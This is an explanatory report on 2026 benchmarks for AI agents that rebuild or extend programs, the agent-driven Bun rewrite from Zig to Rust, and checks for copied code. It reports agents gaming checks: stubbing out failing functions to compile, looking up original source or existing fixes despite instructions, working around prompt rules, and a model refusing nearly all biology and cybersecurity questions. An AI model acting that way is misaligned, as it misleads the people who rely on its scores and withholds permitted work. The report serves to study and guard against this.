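The agent can run the original program with any input and read its documentation, but it has no internet access. It also gets some of the tests and a tool that scores its code against them without ending the session. The remaining tests, 34% of the total on average, stay hidden. The harness uses compaction in long sessions.

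Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, drawn from the original project's own tests, real data and language models. To pass a test, the copy must print exactly the same text as the original, in both its normal output and its error messages. For example, if the original confget prints `no such setting: prot`, a copy that prints `No such setting: prot` fails. A program counts as solved only if the copy passes every test, visible and hidden.

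Epoch AI scores the copy in a separate environment that doesn't contain the original program, so an agent can't pass by submitting a program that secretly calls the original. An agent could store the expected answer to every visible test, but that copy would fail the hidden tests.

MirrorCode lets agents spend far more than most coding benchmarks, which often cap spending at $1 to $10 per task. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, one run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. The run presumably failed, since no model had solved any of the large programs when the benchmark launched.

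### The gotree result

MirrorCode's best-known result involves gotree, a toolkit for working with evolutionary trees. Gotree has more than 40 commands and about 16,000 lines of Go. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

That estimated range is wide. At 40 hours a week, it equals 80 to 680 hours, or roughly 6 to 50 times as long as the agent took.

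The best copies of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a rarely used command for changing date annotations. Under MirrorCode's own rule, gotree therefore remains unsolved, although Epoch AI considers the copies near-perfect and describes the task as solved in its main text. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the model, also reported it as solved in *Import AI 466*. A laboratory that relies on that command might notice the difference, though a biologist who never edits dates probably would not.

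### MirrorCode's scores at launch and on the leaderboard

Epoch AI and METR published preliminary results in April 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had already rebuilt gotree. The full benchmark followed in June, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* gives these solve rates from the launch:

| Model | Solve rate, June 2026 |
|---|---|
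| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 32% |

Even when these models did not solve a program, they typically passed at least 90% of its tests. Leading models from a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. GPT-5.5 cost three times as much to run as GPT-5 on the same tasks, but Claude Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Claude Opus 4.1.

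Epoch AI now also keeps a leaderboard, which uses different settings:

| | Launch study | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | All 25 | The 15 medium and large ones |
| Languages for the copy | Six for small and medium programs | Two, usually Go and Ada |
| Token budget per attempt | 1 billion, except for large programs | 10 billion |
| Time limit | None | 7 days |

Some of these changes raise the score and others lower it. The larger budget should help, but a run like the 19-day one would hit the time limit. Ada is harder because models are trained on relatively little Ada code.

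Leaving out the small programs could have the largest effect. Suppose a model solves all 10 small programs and 4 of the 15 medium and large ones. It scores 56% (14 of 25) when every program counts equally, but only 27% (4 of 15) when the small programs are left out. A later model that scores 40% on the leaderboard may therefore be much better than one that scored 56% at launch.

### How ProgramBench makes its tests

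Researchers at Meta, Stanford and Harvard released ProgramBench on 6 May 2026. Its 200 programs range from small utilities to FFmpeg, which processes video, and the PHP interpreter. The agent chooses the programming language and never sees the tests.

Because there were so many programs, the researchers had an agent write the tests. It could read the original program's source code, documentation and existing tests, and it kept adding tests that ran new parts of the code. The researchers then removed any test that the original did not pass consistently or that a dummy program could pass. The finished benchmark has 248,853 tests.

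Yang and colleagues checked how thorough these tests are by measuring line coverage, the share of the original's lines that run at least once during testing. In a sample of 100 projects, the generated tests covered an average of 79.7% of the lines, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. On 12 projects whose developers had written tests of the whole program, the generated tests covered 62.2%, slightly less than the developers' 66.1%. The generated tests for FFmpeg covered only 46.7%, so a copy could pass them all without reproducing the behaviour of more than half the code.

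The researchers also used an automatic check to flag tests that were too easy, such as those that verified only the exit code, and the agent rewrote them. This cut the share of tests that a dummy program could pass from 18.5% to 3.7%. The researchers then removed the tests that it could still pass.

A test can be unfair in the opposite way, by checking behaviour that the agent rebuilding the program has no reason to try. The test-writing agent could find such behaviour because it could read the source code. Suppose confget has an option `--legacy` that isn't in the manual or the help text. An agent that can only run the program would have to guess the option's name.

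Yang and colleagues audited all 200 tasks and found no test that used an undocumented option or command. Critics dispute this, citing two commands of seqtk, a tool for biological sequences, that appear in the tests but not in the documentation. Even one such test could make it nearly impossible for a model to pass every test, though it would hardly change the percentage passed. The company Vetto has since released 50 new tasks of the same kind with additional fairness checks, described in *ProgramBench Vetted*.

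### ProgramBench's first results

Yang and colleagues tested nine models with the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent. Each run could take up to six hours and 1,000 steps. No model passed every test for any program. Claude Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs, or six of the 200. These are the results for five of the nine models:

| Model | Programs with at least 95% of tests passed | Average calls to the model | Average cost per program |
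|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.0% | 93 | $3.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5% | 260 | $11.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.6% | 475 | $27.09 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 94 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 16 | $0.33 |

Programs that were hard for one model were usually hard for the others. The models did better on simple tools such as fzf, which searches lists, than on FFmpeg or the PHP interpreter.

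The limits on time and steps had little direct effect. In 98.1% of the 1,800 runs, the agent submitted its program before reaching either limit. GPT-5.4 usually stopped after fewer than 20 commands. Agents could not see how many tests they were failing, so a score of zero on this benchmark partly reflects when they chose to stop.

### From no full passes to the scores of autumn 2026

The first full pass came within a week. Lieret (2026), one of ProgramBench's creators, reported in *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* that GPT-5.5 achieved it at two settings that make the model reason for longer. The model wrote its copy in C in one run and in Python in the other.

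The program was cmatrix, which fills the terminal with falling characters. According to BestHub's *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark*, GPT-5.5 needed 34 calls and $3.17. Claude Opus 4.7, also at a very high reasoning setting, made 178 calls, cost $10.74 and still failed 19 tests. Two small bugs caused all the failures. One was that its copy treated colour names as case-sensitive.

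Scores on the whole benchmark then rose quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Model | At least 95% of tests passed | Every test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.0% | 0% |
| 11 May | GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 13.5% | 0.5% |
| 22 October | Claude Opus 5.5 | 70.5% | not given |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2, tested by Vals AI | not given | 19% |

The first row comes from the original paper and the second from a copy of Yang and colleagues' leaderboard. The October and November figures come only from copies of leaderboards, so they are less certain. The October figure is at least plausible, because Claude Opus 5.5 scored highly in Lyu and colleagues' experiment with subagents.

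The last two rows come from different models and different testers, so they can't be combined to show how often a program that passes 95% of the tests goes on to pass them all.

Better models probably explain much of the rise, but perhaps not all of it. Developers can now train models on the same kind of task, as the ProgramGym researchers did, and the original tests and programs are public.

### When another model answers some of the requests

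Scores for Anthropic's Fable models can also include work done by another model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused some requests it classed as biology or cybersecurity, and the older Claude Opus 4.8 then answered them. This affected about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks. The switch could happen partway through a task, and only a separate log entry recorded it.

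Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, included the older model's answers in Fable 5's score. Vals AI published one score that included them and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Vals AI also found that Fable 5 refused nearly all questions about biology and cybersecurity.

This could matter for rebuilding programs, because MirrorCode includes bioinformatics and cryptography tools. If Opus 4.8 wrote part of a copy of gotree, the result would reflect the work of two models. It isn't clear whether the same thing happened in Vals AI's runs with Claude Fable 5.2. Anyone testing such a model should search the logs for these changes and report the affected runs separately.

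### Why the two benchmarks seemed to disagree

In April, MirrorCode's developers announced that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. A month later, ProgramBench reported no full passes at all. The two benchmarks differ in several ways:

| | MirrorCode, launch study | ProgramBench, original paper |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the agent can see | About two thirds | None |
| Claude Opus 4.7's spending | $251 on gotree | $3.81 per program on average |
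| Size of programs | gotree has about 16,000 lines | Median of 8,635 lines |
| Harness | Shell, text editor, test tool and compaction | Shell only |
| What a test checks | Exact match of all printed text | Selected output, exit codes or files |

**Visible tests** probably matter most. If MirrorCode chooses its hidden tests at random, a behaviour of the original program that appears in *m* tests has about a 0.34<sup>m</sup> chance of appearing only in hidden ones. That is 34% for one test, 12% for two and 4% for three. An agent on MirrorCode would therefore see at least one example of most behaviours that affect its score. On ProgramBench, the agent sees no examples and has to think of them itself.

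In Ding and colleagues' experiment on NL2Repo-Bench, showing the agent the tests produced six times as many full passes, which supports this explanation. However, they revealed every test, and their agents worked from a written document instead of a program they could run.

Spending varied enormously between models, but the ProgramBench results suggest that a higher spending limit alone would have changed little, since agents almost always stopped before reaching the existing one. Higher spending also didn't go with better results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about seven times as much as Claude Opus 4.7 and came close on fewer programs.

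More work can still help if something makes the agent do it, as Lyu and colleagues found when they told GPT-5.6 Sol to check the original program's whole public interface. MirrorCode's visible tests may also keep agents working, which would explain part of the difference in spending.

Token budgets matter more directly for large programs. On the harder tasks in MirrorCode's April study, agents were still making progress when they ran out of tokens, according to Axis of Ordinary's *Links for 2026-04-12* (2026). The developers thought Claude Opus 4.6 could plausibly rebuild Pkl, a programming language for configuration files, with more tokens.

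Program size can't explain the disagreement. The median program in ProgramBench is little more than half the size of gotree, and the nine models did not fully reproduce any of the programs in the smaller half either. Size does help explain which programs are hardest within each benchmark.

**The harness** made a large difference on ProgramBench for one fairly small model in the ProgramGym study. But that study didn't use MirrorCode's harness or any of the models in the table of first results. Compaction is unlikely to explain much of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7, because its ProgramBench runs averaged only 93 calls.

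**Scoring** is, if anything, stricter in MirrorCode than in ProgramBench. Both benchmarks require a program to pass every test, but MirrorCode's individual tests also require all the printed text to match. However, MirrorCode presented its copy of gotree as a success with one failed test, while ProgramBench would have put the same copy in its "almost" category.

The choice of programs may also have contributed. Epoch AI says that each MirrorCode task gives the agent enough information to solve it. If some ProgramBench tests do require undocumented commands, even a highly skilled agent would be unlikely to pass every test for those programs. Removing the disputed tests from the original tasks and rescoring the existing copies would be more informative than comparing the same model's results on the original tasks and on Vetto's. That comparison would not settle the question, because the two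 sets contain different programs.

A similar experiment could measure the effect of visible tests. Researchers could run one model on ProgramBench twice, with the same harness and budget, and show it two thirds of the tests in only one run. They could then fairly compare its scores on the remaining third, which would be hidden in both runs.

Someone who wants to replace an old program can use the same arrangement without waiting for that experiment. Running the original gives the correct output for any input, so tests are easy to make. They can record the original's output on real files from daily use, give the agent two thirds of these examples, and keep the rest to check the copy.

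## Extending or rewriting an existing codebase

In May 2026, one engineer used agents to translate Bun, a JavaScript tool with more than half a million lines of code, into another programming language in 11 days. The new version passed all of Bun's tests. On a benchmark where agents repeatedly extend their own small programs, the best agent in autumn 2026 passed every test at only 16% of the steps. Bun was much larger, but its existing code and tests already determined nearly every decision. An agent extending its own program has to choose a design before it knows what the program will need to do next.

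### How SlopCodeBench works

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, split 36 programming problems into 196 steps, which they call checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of a problem, the agent gets a specification and an empty folder. At each later one, it gets new requirements and the folder as it left it, but not the earlier conversation. The specifications describe only what a user could observe, so the agent designs the program itself and then has to build on that design. (In ProjDevBench's completion problems, somebody else wrote the starting code and the requirements stay the same.)

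The agent never sees the tests, which produce three scores for each checkpoint:

- **Core:** the program passes the tests of behaviour that the new specification states or shows in an example.
- **Isolated:** it passes every test of the new requirements, including error handling and less obvious cases.
- **Strict:** it also passes every test from the earlier checkpoints.

Suppose an agent's first version of confget prints the wrong message for a missing setting, and the agent then correctly adds support for JSON files. The second checkpoint counts as solved in isolation but not strictly. Until the agent corrects the message, it can't strictly solve any later checkpoint either.

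### Scores in autumn 2026

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* is the benchmark's current leaderboard, run by a company that helped to fund the research. It lists 34 runs, including these:

| Model and effort setting | Strict | Isolated | Core | Cost per checkpoint | Erosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | $3.87 | 0.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 66.3% | $1.33 | 0.70 |
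| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | $3.84 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | $4.17 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | $0.99 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | $1.51 | 0.49 |

(Erosion, explained below, measures how much of a program's complexity sits in a few complicated functions.)

GPT-6 Astra leads only on the strict score, with 32 checkpoints solved, compared with 29 for GPT-5.5, the best model in the original paper. Each result comes from a single run, so a difference of three checkpoints could easily be chance. None of the 15 models in the paper solved any problem from start to finish.

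These scores barely moved during the months when ProgramBench scores rose steeply. Part of the reason may be that the researchers, while drafting the benchmark, discarded any problem that a leading agent could solve in one attempt. Some tests also depend on details that the specification shows only through an example. Zero2Repo requires a program that passes all the tests for each of its tasks. Reviewers of this benchmark confirmed that every problem was solvable in principle, but Orlanski and colleagues don't report such a program. The highest achievable score may therefore be below 100%.

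### One program through five checkpoints

In the problem code_search, the agent builds a tool that finds pieces of code in a folder of source files:

| Checkpoint | New requirement | What it demands of the design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search Python files for exact text or a text pattern | A plain text search is enough |
| 2 | Search JavaScript and C++ files too | The tool must keep track of each file's language |
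| 3 | Find code by its structure, such as `print($X)`, where `$X` stands for any piece of code | The tool must understand each language's grammar |
| 4 | Select code by its grammatical type, and apply automatic fixes | Each result must carry enough information to change the file |
| 5 | Support Go, Rust and Java | Everything that depends on grammar must work in three more languages |

By the last checkpoint, three features depend on grammar: structural search, selection and fixes. An agent that writes separate code for each combination of feature and language needs 18 pieces, nine of them new at checkpoint 5. An agent that gives all the languages a common interface needs about nine pieces, one for each feature and one for each language, and only three of them are new at checkpoint 5.

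A plain text search is reasonable at checkpoint 1, because the specification contains no hint of what comes later. It becomes a problem if the agent keeps adding to it. In one solution that Orlanski and colleagues reproduce, a single function had reached 117 lines by checkpoint 5 and handled every kind of rule inside one loop.

Claude Opus 4.7 showed the same habit over eight checkpoints of work on forge, a tool for managing shared computing resources. The first version of forge read command-line options with a standard Python library. By the last checkpoint, the agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which contained two nearly identical branches for each of seven options. The main function had grown from 38 lines to 240. Adding an eighth option would take two more branches instead of the one line needed with the library.

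### Measuring how the code deteriorates

Erosion is the share of a program's total "mass" in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent routes through a function, roughly one more than the number of places where it branches. Orlanski and colleagues calculate a function's mass by multiplying its complexity by the square root of its length in lines.

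Suppose confget has three functions with a complexity of 3 and 16 lines each, and one with a complexity of 12 and 36 lines. The small functions each have a mass of 3 × √16 = 12, and the large one has a mass of 12 × √36 = 72. Only the large one is above the threshold, so erosion is its share of the total mass, 72 / 108, or about 0.67. In forge, the main function's complexity rose from 13 to 92, and its mass became about 18 times as large.

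Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once.

Erosion rose over the course of 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The researchers also measured 473 open-source Python projects:

| | Agents' programs | Open-source projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
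| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers wrote many of the patterns after looking at agents' code, so the patterns are more likely to catch agents' bad habits than people's. The sample also includes only projects that people still maintain, and a badly structured project is more likely to have been abandoned.

The leaderboard lists a verbosity of 0.158 for GPT-6 Astra, lower than the average for the open-source projects. It also lists 82.6% of the agent's lines as matching a wasteful pattern. These figures are incompatible if verbosity counts every such line, so at least one of the columns must measure something else.

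### Does messy code cause the later failures?

Across the models in the paper, the core score fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, and the cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. The evidence that deteriorating code caused this is weak, since erosion had almost no correlation with the next checkpoint's pass rate (−0.018). The number of lines of code correlated more strongly with the next pass rate (−0.212) and also correlated with the next cost (0.502). The later requirements may also be harder. To separate these causes, researchers would have to give agents the same late requirement with a clean codebase and with a messy one.

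Telling the agent to write tidy code did not improve its scores. Orlanski and colleagues added instructions against overlong functions, needless checks and similar faults. The instructions cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but its strict score fell from 14.8% to 9.2%. For most models, the code started out cleaner but still deteriorated from one checkpoint to the next at about the same rate as without the instructions. On the leaderboard, higher effort settings likewise lowered erosion for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 but barely changed how many checkpoints either one solved.

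Tidier code may still be worth having for the people who must read it later, though the benchmark doesn't test that.

Other tests of long-term development, including SWE-EVO, SWE-CI and EvoClaw, take their tasks from the histories of mature open-source projects. EvoClaw chains an agent's changes across 98 milestones, and Orlanski and colleagues report that its pass rates fall from 80% to 38%. Its agents start with an architecture that people designed, so a poor initial design by the agent can't fully explain the decline.

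### Translating Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a browser and also installs, bundles and tests them. Bun's creator describes the translation in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Sumner is an interested party, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

Sumner wrote the original in Zig, which requires programmers to free memory themselves. JavaScript frees memory automatically. Bun has to combine the two systems, and mistakes in doing so had caused a long series of memory leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes, and Rust can run clean-up code automatically.

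The old version had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner decided to translate it file by file with the same architecture and to improve the Rust code later. The work went through six stages:

1. **Rules.** Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a porting guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data must stay in memory and recorded this in a table.
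2. **Trial.** Agents translated three files, and others compared the results with the originals and the guide.
3. **Translation.** Agents translated all the files. None of the new code worked yet.
4. **Compilation.** The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the system divided among 64 agents.
5. **First runs.** Agents got `bun --version` to work, and then the other commands one at a time.
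6. **Tests.** Agents fixed failing tests until the whole suite passed on six combinations of operating system and processor.

About 50 workflows, which were scripted loops that handed tasks to many agents at once, carried out these stages. Usually, one agent wrote a change, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the author's reasoning, and were instructed to assume the change was wrong. In one change that had compiled without an error, a reviewer noticed that the code freed a block of memory while another library was still using it.

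Sumner monitored the loops for most of the 11 days. When something went wrong, he changed the loop's instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Early on, agents sharing a folder ran git commands that hid or discarded one another's work, so he banned those commands. Later, when he asked the agents to make everything compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. They also wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both problems stopped within a few hours.

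Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The agents' work would have cost around $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or about 31 cents per line of the original code. Very little of that paid for writing the code once. At roughly ten tokens per line, the million or so lines the port added would take 10 million output tokens, but the agents produced 690 million. The rest must have gone on planning, review and repair.

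### How Sumner checked the new version

Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and run on Bun itself, so they work whatever language Bun is written in. On Debian Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests in 4,174 files, which make about 1.39 million checks. When the suite first ran on the team's test servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, the number had fallen to 23. According to Sumner, nobody deleted or skipped a test, and he confirmed that the tests were actually running.

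As a second check, the reviewing agents compared the Rust code with the Zig code. Sumner checked that they were catching real differences, read a lot of the code side by side, and tried various commands before merging the port on 14 May.

The agents could see every test while they worked, but they also had the complete original source code, which reduces the risk that they wrote code only to pass the tests. No outsider ran a separate set of tests before the merge, so the first independent check came from users.

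### What broke

By July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions, meaning things that worked in the old version but failed in the new one. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

This could easily happen in a port of confget from Go to Rust. If `values` is a table of settings with no entry for `"prot"`, the expression `values["prot"]` gives an empty string in Go but stops the program in Rust.

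Sumner explains four of Bun's regressions:

| Difference between the versions | What users saw |
|---|---|
| Zig's `assert` runs the code inside it in every build; Rust's `debug_assert!` leaves that code out of release builds | Live reloading failed in some React projects |
| The Zig code ignored a leftover byte at the end of a text; the Rust library stops the program | Some text files crashed Bun |
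| An agent left a placeholder of 64 where the Zig code had a block size of 2,048 | The limit on stored file names fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects exceeded it |
| The Zig code processed colour markers before inserting names into a message; the Rust code did so afterwards | An extra "r" appeared after package names |

The lower limit on file names also exposed a bug that the agents had copied from the Zig code, which could write one position past the end of a list. Bun's Zig releases for macOS and Linux didn't check for such writes, but Rust does, so the new version stopped with an error.

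More than a million checks had missed all of these problems. In the case of `debug_assert!`, only the release build failed, so it makes sense to run at least one full round of tests on exactly the build that users will receive.

### What has happened since the merge

Claude Code, which runs on Bun, switched to the Rust version on 17 June. Sumner says it started 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim that the new version was in wide use.

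Prisma, a database tools company, ran the same memory-leak test on both versions. The Zig version's memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds and kept growing in a longer run. A preview of the Rust version never used more than about 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds.

The stable release took much longer than the port. Sumner had announced it for 7 July, but *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) came out on 20 August, 98 days after the merge. The team also added many features during that time. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen), a long-time user complains about the missed dates and counts more than 5,000 open pull requests. He also argues that Bun's many "unsafe" blocks, where Rust relaxes some of its memory checks, undermine the reason for the rewrite.

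By Sumner's count, about 4% of the Rust code sat in such blocks in July. Many are single lines that call C or C++ libraries, which Bun will continue to use. The port therefore kept some of the old risks, but most of the code now gets checks that Zig didn't provide. For example, when Sumner measured one leak, the old version used 6,745 MB of memory after 2,000 builds of a small project in one process, and the new one used 609 MB.

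The wider improvements in the August release are harder to credit to Rust. The release reduced memory use by up to 35%, but Jarred and colleagues also replaced one of Bun's memory allocators, and their figures include all changes since version 1.3.0. The macOS version is about 1 MB larger than before, although the port initially made it 5.5 MB smaller.

Bun 1.4.1 then fixed 202 issues, and *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) listed another 166 in October. These totals include old bugs, so they don't show how many regressions the port caused beyond the first 19.

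### Why a port differs from a new design

Bun's old code already defined what each file does, what each function returns and which parts depend on one another. This let Sumner divide the work into 1,448 translations that agents could do at the same time, each with an original to compare against. An agent on SlopCodeBench also starts each checkpoint with existing code, but it can't tell from that code whether the design will suit the next requirement.

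Errors also accumulate differently when an agent extends a program. During the port, the correct behaviour stayed fixed, so each repair brought the program closer to it and the list of failing tests kept shrinking. In an extension, the requirements change and each step builds on the last. A weak design doesn't fail any test when the agent chooses it, so the agent has no immediate reason to correct it.

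A wrong rule in the porting guide can also spread errors, because agents will repeat the mistake in every file where the rule applies. The trial on three files was a low-effort way to look for such mistakes before they spread to the other 1,445.

The two results are not a controlled comparison. The agents on Bun had an expert supervisor, visible tests and a budget of $165,000, while those on SlopCodeBench worked alone for a few dollars per checkpoint. No experiment has yet measured how much of the difference comes from the task.

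### When to start again

A faithful port keeps the old design, including its faults. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) sharply criticizes Bun's original code. Kelley created Zig, so he isn't neutral, but if he is right, the Rust version has most of the same structural problems. A port suits a project whose main problem is its language. If the main problem is the architecture, someone has to design a new one, and the old code is much less useful as a guide.

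Suppose confget reads each settings file into a table of names and values and discards the comments. Its users now want to change a setting without losing their comments, and several more editing features are planned. Working around the old design costs $6 per feature. A rewrite costs $30, including tests, and reduces the cost to $3 per feature, so it breaks even after ten features: 30 / (6 − 3) = 10. If only two or three are planned, extending the old version is cheaper.

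Snorkel AI claims that rewriting a codebase is often easier than extending code written by an agent, but provides no measurements. Trying both is affordable for programs as small as those in SlopCodeBench. Running GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting through all the checkpoints of a typical problem costs about $21. One agent could extend the existing program while another builds a new version from all the requirements so far. The second agent can design for requirements that the first one didn't know about when it started. The owner can run the same hidden tests on both versions.

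With a large program that people already use, the effort of finding regressions matters more than the effort of writing code. Mitchell Hashimoto, a software developer quoted by Willison (2026), concluded from the port that Bun could move to almost any language in a week or two. That seems plausible for getting the tests to pass, but few projects have a test suite as thorough as Bun's, and even Bun needed three more months before a stable release. If the tests cover little of the program, the owner should first record the old program's output on real inputs, as in the previous section. Licence terms, which the next section covers, may also restrict a rewrite.

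The old program may also keep changing while someone rewrites it. Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. In November 2026, he said that curl had received more than 200 bug fixes in a little over three weeks, and that none of the recent Rust rewrites had them (quoted in Willison, 2026). At that rate, a rewrite that took a year would be missing more than 2,000 fixes. Sumner largely avoided this problem because his port took 11 days and then replaced the original, so the team had only one version to maintain.

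## Checking for recalled, copied or looked-up code

An agent that seems to have written a program from scratch may have remembered the original source code, found it during the run, or reworded a copy that was already in its folder. Hidden tests can't detect this, because working copied code also passes them. When agents had internet access in a ProgramBench experiment, a panel of judges flagged the three stronger models for cheating on 20% to 36% of tasks. In a 2026 study, agents rewrote open-source projects with access to the originals, and most of the rewrites still scored low on a standard test for copied code.

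When an agent recalls or looks up a program's code, its score is a poor guide to how it will do on a new program. If the agent rewrites existing code, the original's licence may still apply to the new version.

### Code the model remembers

Language models train on large amounts of public code. The median project in ProgramBench is 7.9 years old, so most of the benchmark's source code was probably public long before the models finished training. If confget were a popular open-source tool, a model might reproduce its error message and exit code from memorized source code, without running the original program.

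A completion test, a common way to check for memorized text, gives the model the start of a passage and checks whether the model continues it word for word. The test can give both false positives and false negatives. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues showed in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that a model can complete a passage exactly even when no training text overlaps with it enough to count as a copy. A model can also remember how a piece of code works and write it differently, which a search for matching text would miss.

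Epoch AI screened MirrorCode's programs for signs that models had memorised them. Models rebuilt several programs that passed the screen and failed to rebuild some that showed evidence of memorisation. Epoch AI concludes that memorisation did not dominate the results but may have contributed to them.

Measuring how much recall helps the models would require comparing programs they remember with similarly difficult ones they don't, and MirrorCode's 25 programs include few such pairs. Rein and colleagues still expect the abilities the benchmark measures to carry over to code the models have never seen.

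### Forcing a different programming language

In a second set of ProgramBench runs, Yang and colleagues required the agents to use a different language from the original program's. A model that was reproducing source code from memory should do worse under this rule. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.6 scored noticeably lower, but all three GPT models gained 4.2 points, and the other four models' scores hardly changed.

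These results do not establish that only the Opus models relied on memory. The agents had already chosen a different language in half of the original runs, and the new rule also pushed them towards Python, which rose from 36% to 51% of runs. Yang and colleagues suggest that models may not choose the language they work best in, so the rule could have accidentally improved some models' results and worsened others'.

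Requiring a different programming language doesn't rule out recall. A model that remembers a program's Go code could translate it into Python, much as Sumner's agents translated Bun from Zig.

A fairer test would apply the same rule to programs the model can't have seen. If a model's score fell by 6 points on well-known programs and by 5 on unseen ones, the change of language would explain most of the fall.

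The length of the solutions is some evidence that the models didn't recite the original code in full. Among solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median had 1,173 lines, compared with 3,068 for the originals. The models could still have remembered the parts that are hard to work out.

### Programs the model has not seen

A model cannot directly recall a project's code if the source has never been public or became public only after the model's training ended. For this reason, Zero2Repo proposes adding newer and private projects to its set, which is mostly made up of well-known ones.

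MirrorCode keeps three of its 25 programs private, and two of those are among the 15 on the leaderboard. Each model attempts these two programs three times in each of two languages, for 12 runs in total. Those runs could reveal a collapse in performance on private programs, but they are too few to detect a modest drop. Keeping a task private also prevents developers from training on it, but a model could still remember the program's source code if that code was ever public.

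Using new projects guards against recall only until later models train on them. New projects also resemble older ones, so a model trained on a hundred TOML readers will write the next one more easily. This familiarity is less of a concern because it would also help the model write a customer's new program.

### Code the agent looks up

Yang and colleagues also ran four models with unrestricted internet access and instructions not to cheat. Nine judges (three copies each of three language models) read the commands from every run, looking for agents that had obtained the original source code or submitted a thin wrapper around the original program. A task was flagged if at least five judges found a violation. This happened on 36% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 21% for Claude Opus 4.6, 20% for Gemini 3 Flash and 1% for GPT-5 mini.

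For the first three models, looking up source code accounted for 79% to 95% of the violations. The judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of these models' tasks. Across all four models, the judges' agreement was 0.57 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Much of the disagreement was about what counted as cheating. On one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the source code of outside libraries that the original program used. Five judges called this cheating, and four thought it legitimate because the libraries were not the program itself. On another task, the model read the project's public programming documentation, which four judges called cheating and five considered legitimate. The flagged rates are therefore rough estimates that could change under a slightly different rule.

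The ProgramBench team responded by blocking internet access for the main benchmark. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that the team later found agents cheating even without access. A high ProgramBench score is therefore more convincing if someone has also inspected the runs behind it.

Looking up answers is also common in bug-fixing benchmarks, where the corrected code is often public. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved an existing fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro, one such benchmark. Scores dropped sharply after Jain's team restricted access to the internet and the project's history. Cursor, which published this analysis, sells its own coding agent. The rate may be quite different for whole projects.

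### Defences against lookup

**Blocking network access** is the simplest defence. Yang and colleagues first tried listing forbidden actions in the prompt, but more capable models found ways around the wording, and some were unsure what it allowed. An agent without a network can't install libraries, so the tester has to supply them in advance. Senior SWE-Bench instead allows connections only to a short list of approved sites.

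Yang and colleagues found that build files and version history left in the starting folder could reveal the original code, so they now prepare the program in one container and copy only the executable into another.

**Separate scoring**, as in MirrorCode, prevents an agent from passing off the original program as its own. ProgramBench guards against this by deleting any file identical to the original before scoring. Epoch AI also told an agent to cheat if it could, and no attempt succeeded against the current setup. But separate scoring doesn't catch source code that the agent found and copied, because the copy works without the original.

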